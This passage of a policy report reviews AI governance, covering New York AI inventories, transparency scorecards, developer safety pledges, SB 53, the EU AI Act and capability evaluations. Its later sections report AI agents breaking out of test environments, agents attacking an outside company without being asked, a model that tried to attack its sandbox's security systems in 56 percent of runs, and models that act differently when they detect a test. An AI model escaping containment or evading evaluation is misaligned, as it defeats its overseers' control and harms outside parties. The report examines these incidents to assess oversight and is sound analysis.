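New York's experience suggests that complete inventories of AI tools are hard to get. In 2023 the State Comptroller criticised "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance in city agencies. City & State (2026) reports that a follow-up three years later found some progress but still no complete inventory of the city's AI tools. Without one, neither the public nor the city can tell which systems lack a risk assessment.

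New York State requires its agencies to report their AI systems but leaves them to decide which systems count. News From The States quotes a warning that agencies "could reach different conclusions" about whether the duty covers particular systems. The state then narrowed the duty from "state entities" to "state agencies" without clarifying whether it still applies to bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs New York City's subway. The same discretion made Local Law 144 so hard to assess, but here the state has given it to its own agencies and could withdraw it by issuing a memo.

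Registers also differ from hiring audits in who can use them. Someone who loses a benefit can't switch to another government, so consumer choice doesn't protect them. An entry is more likely to help a lawyer or journalist who already suspects a bad decision and needs to know whether software was involved. For that purpose, an accurate entry about a system that decides benefits is more useful than many entries about software that transcribes meetings.

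### Effects on discrimination and wrong decisions

None of these studies of Local Law 144 shows that employers discriminate less because of it. *Null Compliance* argues that the law's design makes it impossible for researchers to know whether discrimination has fallen or risen. They can't follow the ratios over time because nobody collects the audits centrally and there is no way to identify the employers that should have published one. There is also no evidence here that the government registers have reduced wrong decisions. The Comptroller's reviews of the city's AI governance looked at inventories and safeguards, which come several steps before any decision about a person.

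"Impossible" is too strong if researchers can collect their own data. They could send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, and compare how the gap in callbacks changed in New York and in nearby cities without such a law. But the effect across the whole city could be tiny. Suppose 5 percent of employers publish an audit, and those employers cut their racial gap by a fifth. The citywide gap would shrink by

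0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

or 1 percent. If 10 percent of applications get a callback and the gap between groups is 3 percentage points, the change would be 0.03 points, and detecting it reliably would take tens of millions of applications.

Researchers could far more easily study only employers that use covered tools, and compare their selection rates before and after their first audit. Suppliers of hiring software already hold this kind of data, as the study of 4 million applications shows. A city that wanted to know whether its law works could require suppliers to share the data with researchers.

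There is a little evidence that the law changes behaviour. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply, though it still uses them elsewhere. *Null Compliance* describes this kind of internal rethinking as the most likely way for the law to have an effect. Whether it helps applicants depends on how the company chooses people instead. At Jobindex, recruiters who skipped the AI's list treated women and men more equally than the AI alone did. But a New York employer that stops using the software no longer has to audit, so no published ratio will show whether its recruiters are more biased than the software was.

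## What frontier developers promise, disclose and withdraw

Researchers studying New York's hiring law can't tell which employers should have published an audit. Those studying frontier developers mostly avoid this problem, because the leading general-purpose models come from a few well-known companies. Several groups now score these companies on what they publish and whether they keep their promises.

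### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) Each indicator covers one kind of information, such as the size of the training data or the results of risk tests. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Every company could contest its scores before publication.

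The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they met 15 percent of the indicators on average. They met 25 percent of the indicators on how people use their models and 26 percent of those on computing power.

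Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability evaluations, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, whereas reporting risks could expose the company to lawsuits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI tests, such as tests of fairness and privacy.

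IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list. But IBM reported that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, a small sum in this industry, so it probably had fewer valuable secrets to protect than a frontier developer does.

### How much of the fall is real

The researchers changed both the indicators and the companies between 2024 and 2025. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several others stricter. Five companies left the index and four joined it. The scores of the nine companies in both editions make it possible to separate these changes:

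| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that stayed, in 2024 | About 55 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 in 2025 | 41 |

The nine companies fell by only five or six points. The other two thirds of the fall came from changes in the list. The newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and the companies that left had scored above average.

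Part of the remaining fall comes from how the team gathered information. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that submit reports can disclose unpublished information, and in 2025 those that did submit scored about twice as high as the rest. Scores for the seven companies that submitted reports in both years fell by less than two points on average, which stricter indicators could easily explain.

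Some companies moved far more than that small average, in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. All five lost points, with an average drop of 11.

New indicators can't explain why companies stopped disclosing some facts. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it used, though it still disclosed the type. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from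 74 percent. So the 17-point fall greatly exaggerates the change at a typical company, but some of the largest developers did become more secretive.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and could let a thief run it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that the companies had met them.

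Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies, and the average was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence by the end of 2024. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them. This method is especially poor for assessing security, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. If the public documents are accurate, the true compliance rate on weight security could be anywhere from 17 to 100 percent.

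The Transparency Index hints at how much companies had left undisclosed. In 2025, eight of its 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights, some of them for the first time because the researchers had asked. The two studies cover different companies, so their figures aren't a before-and-after comparison. The studies also aren't fully independent, since Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

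The scoring can also be too generous. A company that makes no images or audio automatically passed the indicators on watermarking them, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 percent. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no way to monitor the promises. Their scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent, but the researchers suspect the early signatories' practices were already closer to what the White House wanted.

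### The AI Safety Index

The third scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), tries to measure safety practices as well as openness. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey. It sorted 37 indicators into six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ in "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

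Companies can do well on one scorecard and badly on another:

| Company | Transparency Index, 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 | White House promises | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 83% | C |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 77% | C |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 67% | D+ |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Did not sign | F |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | Did not sign | F |
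| IBM | 64 | 95 | 53% | Not graded |

The institute's views affect what it measures. Companies gain credit for endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, for their positions on AI safety laws and for answering the institute's own survey. A careful company would lose marks for opposing regulation. Outsiders also can't recalculate the grades, because each expert chose how to weight the evidence and the institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential.

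The Safety Index and the 2025 Transparency Index rank companies in a similar order, which suggests that the ranking isn't peculiar to one index. Across the eight companies that appear in both, the rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. But both indexes rely heavily on what companies publish, so they could both overrate a company that writes good documents.

### Pledges to pause

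According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

Anthropic's own documents support this. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell too far behind. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It keeps some commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that its rivals are doing the same.

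The finding is solid for Anthropic but harder to check for the other three companies, because the institute's key findings don't compare their old wording with the new. Support is weakest for OpenAI and Meta, since the institute tells Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats on pausing but doesn't mention pausing in its recommendations to the other two.

Anthropic cites a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Semafor reports that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this argument, since in it a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But a promise that lapses when rivals press ahead offers no protection in a close race, which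 is when people would need it most. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic (2026) has since given the trust that helps govern the company the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do without a policy. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the change as giving up hard commitments, but credits the company for saying so openly instead of breaking its promises quietly.

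Anthropic has made smaller changes to its own rules. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed tests. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to cover. Outsiders know about these changes because Anthropic publishes its old policies and explains the revisions.

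### From voluntary promises to legal duties

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties:

| Source of the duty | Who decides what it requires | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | The government and the companies | Nobody | None |
| Voluntary safety framework | The company | The company | None |
| SB 53 | Legislators require a framework, but the company writes it | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
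| AI Act | Legislators, with a code of practice as one way to comply | The AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The laws probably had some effect on companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Wan and colleagues note that Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the same risk. The timing and matching wording are decent evidence of the laws' influence, but the companies might have revised their frameworks anyway.

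It is harder to argue that the laws made frameworks stricter. The institute says the new frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. At OpenAI, for instance, executives can overrule the internal safety group. xAI's framework is easy to comply with because, the institute found, the company has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

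Making promises enforceable may encourage companies to promise less. Under SB 53, a large developer risks a fine if it breaks its published framework, but it can avoid that risk by removing a difficult promise first. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it cited competition as the reason and says it handles the law's requirements in separate documents. The low fines also make competition the more plausible explanation.

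The EU code had probably not made companies more open by 2025. Its signatories scored 11 points higher on the Transparency Index than other companies, but the code had only just come out, and Wan and colleagues don't think it had affected the scores. The gap also depends heavily on individual companies. It shrinks to 4 points without IBM, a signatory, and grows to 19 without AI21 Labs, which didn't sign.

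Mistral signed the entire code, yet the institute's experts told it to publish a full safety framework. European law requires little of this information to be public, so a company can satisfy the AI Office and still do badly on a public scorecard.

### An alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework calls for safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

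OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. The company said it had explained this in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The accusation is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

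This dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53 whichever side is right. The developer writes the rule it must follow, so any vagueness works in its favour. To punish OpenAI, the state would have to prove what OpenAI's own words required. A minimum standard written by the state would make such cases easier to decide. But the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the safety report.

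Incidents may prompt bigger changes than the law has. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after its agents broke out of a test environment. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, according to the article.

### Compliance statements on Hugging Face

Thousands of smaller developers also share models in Europe, many through Hugging Face, which also hosts datasets and applications. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched the descriptions, or "cards", that people attach to their uploads on the site. Of more than 4.2 million cards, 1,394 mentioned the AI Act, or about one in 3,000.

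Of those 1,394 cards, 81 percent contained statements about compliance or responsibility, many of them only a sentence or two long. Some owners claimed to comply, and others told users in the EU that the law applied to their use of the model. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements mostly concern who is responsible for compliance and seldom explain how to achieve it.

The figure of one in 3,000 suggests that few people have made the Act part of their routine documentation, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine suppliers. It is not a compliance rate, because many uploads fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, open-source models have partial exemptions, and an owner can provide the right documents without naming the law.

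Some owners misunderstood the law. One argued that a model was exempt because its training used too little computing power, but that threshold comes from non-binding guidance, not the Act. Other users did little to correct such mistakes. They reported 15 alleged violations in the site's discussions. One person filed ten of those reports, and others reported that person for spam in three cases.

At least one response to the AI Act seems to have gone beyond paperwork. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, withdrew support for both models, partly to prepare for the Act. It is unclear whether this prevented any harm, since people who already had copies could keep using them.

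### What disclosure scores show about risk

The best argument for publication is that other people can use what developers publish. Readers of Anthropic's new policy pointed out that its threshold for AI research could be interpreted in different ways, and the company clarified it five weeks later. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns developers' safety documents into trading cards, so that people can compare models and find gaps in the reporting. Scorecards also get developers to release more information, such as the new disclosures about weight security. None of this makes a model safer by itself, but a developer that expects criticism has a reason to do the work it will have to describe.

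The opposing argument is that scores reward the ability to produce documents. The average score on the 2025 Transparency Index rose by almost 10 points during the weeks when companies could respond to their draft scores, while the models stayed the same. Almost all of IBM's answers copied the format of the examples the researchers supplied. All indicators count equally, so publishing an organisation chart earns as much as publishing a risk evaluation. The index's "Risks" and "Model Mitigations" sections together contain only ten of the 100 indicators, so a company could score zero in both and still get 90 overall.

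A high total score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A few individual answers are more informative. In 2025, five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. A regulator could ask the other companies for the same information, but it would still need a way to check the answers.

Nobody has shown that companies with better scores cause less harm, and it's hard to tell from incident counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hold three of the four highest grades on the AI Safety Index, and all three disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken out of tests. But they also build some of the most capable models, and a company that kept such an event secret would have fewer incidents on record.

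## Capability tests and the decisions that followed them

Several developers have delayed, restricted or redesigned a release because of a capability evaluation. None of the other instruments has such a clear record of changing what frontier developers do. Whether these changes made anyone safer depends partly on how well a test's results predict what happens outside the test.

### How a capability evaluation works

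In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's abilities and risks, shows how these tests work in practice.

Evaluators start with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm with the AI and how. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, the AI significantly helps people with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In the second, it significantly helps a better-resourced team with experts make a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

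The evaluators then choose tasks that test the ability in question. Automated question sets are cheap enough to run on many versions of a model. In red-teaming, specialists spend longer with the model and adapt their questions to its answers. Uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without AI. The result depends on the baseline, and Anthropic uses the tools people had in 2023. Mythos Preview would look less dangerous if Anthropic compared it with the chatbots of early 2026.

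The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full performance. Without it, a low score could just mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Anthropic removes the safeguards that make the model refuse, gives it search and research tools, and rewrites the prompts after studying where the model failed. For automated tests, Anthropic reports the highest score any version achieved. The red-teaming and uplift trials take longer, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version and used the automated scores to argue that the earlier version was about as capable as the final one.

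The developer compares the results with the thresholds in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal safety group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

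These thresholds are written as descriptions and don't set a pass mark. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. If a model breaks into three out of ten such systems in a test, someone at the company still has to decide whether three counts as "many".

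### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves, but Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, which tested it for risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. METR, a nonprofit, specialises in measuring what AI agents can do without human help.

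Outside testers depend on the developer for access, which rarely extends to a model's internal workings. While testing its model Astra in August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it would work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations". Anthropic used its outside testers' results in its own risk assessment, so it decided how much weight to give them.

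### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and how useful or dangerous it is in practice, and they give three reasons for it.

Some tests don't measure what they are meant to. A model may, for instance, find the right answer to a multiple-choice question through a shortcut. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten popular tests of AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. In one of these tests, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks.

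Good scores also don't guarantee good behaviour with real users. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard tests.

Finally, testers can't foresee every way people will use a model. Public tests have large gaps even for dangers regulators have already named. Caban cites an analysis of almost 195,000 test questions, which found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers have private tests for some of these. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

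Scoring adds another source of error. Caban examined 55 papers on testing AI agents, and 26 did not report whether graders agreed more often than chance would predict. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share across the field could be lower.

A flawed test can still be good enough for some decisions. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) distinguishes discovering a failure from estimating how often it happens. If a model gives usable help with a chemical weapon even once, that may justify restricting the model, even though nobody knows how often it would happen in real use. A test with no failures doesn't justify leaving the model unrestricted in the same way, because under the rule of three the true failure rate could still be above zero.

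### Uplift trials in biology

Uplift trials are meant to narrow the evaluation gap by including human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. Its 153 participants, who had very little laboratory experience, spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, with no instructions beyond the goal of each task.

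The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
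| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

Everyone had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

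Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Out of 1,000 similar people, about 66 would succeed without AI and an estimated 87 with it, though the number with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 155.

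The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert results.

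The two trials used many of the same models, so better AI doesn't explain the difference. Laboratory work needs manual skill and practised observation, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trials also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, while Hong and colleagues required people to complete three difficult tasks in a row. Someone who gets much better at answering questions may still fail one of those tasks.

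For a regulator, the laboratory result is the better guide to what novices could do in mid-2025, but models have improved a great deal since then, so it is a poor guide to what they could do now. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. In a later Anthropic trial with Mythos Preview, people with biology PhDs tried to construct catastrophic scenarios. None produced a plan without critical shortcomings, although experts could regularly construct largely feasible plans.

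### METR's trials with software developers

AI could also become dangerous by speeding up AI research, leaving people less time to deal with each new model. METR has measured whether AI speeds up programming, which is one part of that research. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks in software projects the developers knew well.

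The developers took 19 percent longer to complete the tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

METR (2026) reports results from a larger trial with newer tools that began in August 2025. Among ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. Among 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4 percent, and the interval also included zero.

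METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20 percent, but if the developer withholds two of the four tasks where AI helps from the trial, it will measure only 12.5 percent. As AI improves, people become less willing to work without it, so this kind of trial becomes harder to run while its results become more important.

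The first trial also found that developers misjudged their own speed, which matters for how companies apply their thresholds. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Because the model got top marks on many of the most objective tests, Anthropic had to rely more on trends in performance and on reports from its own staff, which it calls "inherently subjective". The developers in METR's trial were wrong about whether AI was helping them, so staff reports are a weak basis for this decision.

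### Safeguards and restrictions after tests

Anthropic was one of the companies that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that uplift trials on acquiring such weapons contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. They also note that earlier uplift trials were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants. A trial of that size can't measure the risk precisely, but it can justify a precaution when the possible harm is enormous and the precaution imposes fairly little burden.

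It is harder to say how well the safeguards worked. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But only 11 percent used Claude Opus 4, so this finding is weak evidence about the stricter protections Anthropic had added.

Early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before allowing wide internal use of a model. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic restricted access to partners that maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems.

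This case is less useful as evidence for safety frameworks because, according to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic chose to hold the model back because of the test results. A less cautious company with the same framework and the same results could have released it.

OpenAI's decision on Astra followed its framework much more closely. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required OpenAI to slow development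 until the right safeguards were in place.

Capability testing explains only part of the delay in the Astra case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in training that followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to get that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the decision. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the company suspected that the model had seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 newer flaws. During that test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests, led by experts, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

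*OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the model on 4 September, four weeks after the pause began. The public version had stronger safeguards, and *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that they could also interrupt legitimate work. Only a small group of testers initially got access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

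OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company has since asked California to make monitoring during development a legal requirement. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, said such a rule could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

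### Missed problems and reworded thresholds

In the Hugging Face break-in, agents attacked an outside company without being asked to, a problem that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI had rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity, but that rating describes what a model can do if someone asks. The company had focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and had left out some other work in which models could use tools.

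After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the runs, and Astra in none. At a rate of 56 percent, the chance of five clean runs in a row is 0.44⁵, or less than 2 percent, so OpenAI could probably have found the problem with a handful of runs if it had thought of the test earlier.

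Anthropic's testing had gaps too. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and to trust monitoring of the model's written reasoning too much. Anthropic disclosed this itself and isn't confident that it has found every such problem.

Developers can also change the threshold. Anthropic's policy refers to models that "significantly help" an expert team make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic admits that Mythos Preview and many other models already do this if the phrase is read literally, because they make people more productive in general. The company says it meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert. Mythos Preview is below the threshold under that interpretation, which Anthropic will probably write into the policy.

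The narrower reading is sensible, since a threshold that every good chatbot crosses can't guide decisions. But a company that interprets its own threshold after seeing the results has a conflict of interest, and outsiders can't tell from the new wording alone whether the company has clarified the threshold or weakened it. Anthropic has also broadened a threshold, the one on AI that could sabotage important work, and believes the new version covers several of its past models.

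An outside body could reduce this conflict by writing the thresholds or by ruling on whether a model has crossed them. An easier option is for developers to publish, before testing starts, which results would count as crossing a threshold. Hong and colleagues did something similar by registering their main measure before the trial began, so they could not later replace it with the more favourable result on growing cells.

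### Early access for the US government

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice.

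On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could restore them on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The executive order does not formally require AI developers to get permission before selling a model, as a licensing system would. But a company that has seen the government force a rival's models off the market has a strong reason to get approval first. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration "voluntarily". That is legally accurate, though OpenAI had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the administration.

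If this is licensing, it lacks some of the usual protections. An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, so companies know what they must show and the public can check whether officials apply the rules consistently. The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the testing framework. Without those details, outsiders can't judge whether the government restricted the models because of a dangerous test result, or what had changed when it let them return.

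Early access could still be useful. Government testers may know about secret threats, and they don't profit from a release. A 30-day window is also longer than OpenAI needed to get from its first warning about Astra to a confirmed rating. But the laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks, not counting the analysis, so the window is too short for the type of test that best reflects what people can do with a model in the real world.

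### Changed decisions and reduced risk

All these cases are evidence of changed behaviour, but the evidence of reduced risk is thinner and mostly indirect. Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is limited, partly because companies report few incidents.

For Astra, OpenAI has published some figures on the safeguards themselves. In tests of attempts to get around its protections, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, a reduction of about four fifths. If an attacker could make ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is

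1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or 59 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol the same calculation gives more than 99 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further layers of protection that could stop a request or close the attacker's account. The safeguards probably do reduce the risk, but by less against a persistent attacker than the refusal rate suggests.

The restriction on Mythos Preview works by giving defenders a head start, and the head start lasts only until someone else builds and releases a similar model. Astra, which has comparable abilities according to OpenAI's tests, came out about five months after Anthropic announced the restriction. Suppose, as an invented figure, that defenders with early access repair 10 percent of the remaining serious flaws each month. After five months they would have repaired

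1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41 percent of them. That would be a substantial benefit, even though the restriction did nothing to stop other companies from developing the same abilities. At 1 percent a month, the head start would have dealt with only about 5 percent of the flaws.

The two previously unknown flaws that Astra found during testing are the closest thing here to a measured reduction in risk. On 1 September OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers repair the flaws and users install the update, attackers can no longer exploit them, whichever AI they have. Anthropic's partners could provide the same kind of evidence by publishing how many serious flaws they found with Mythos Preview, how many they repaired, and how many attackers had already exploited.

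## Continuous evaluation of systems already in use

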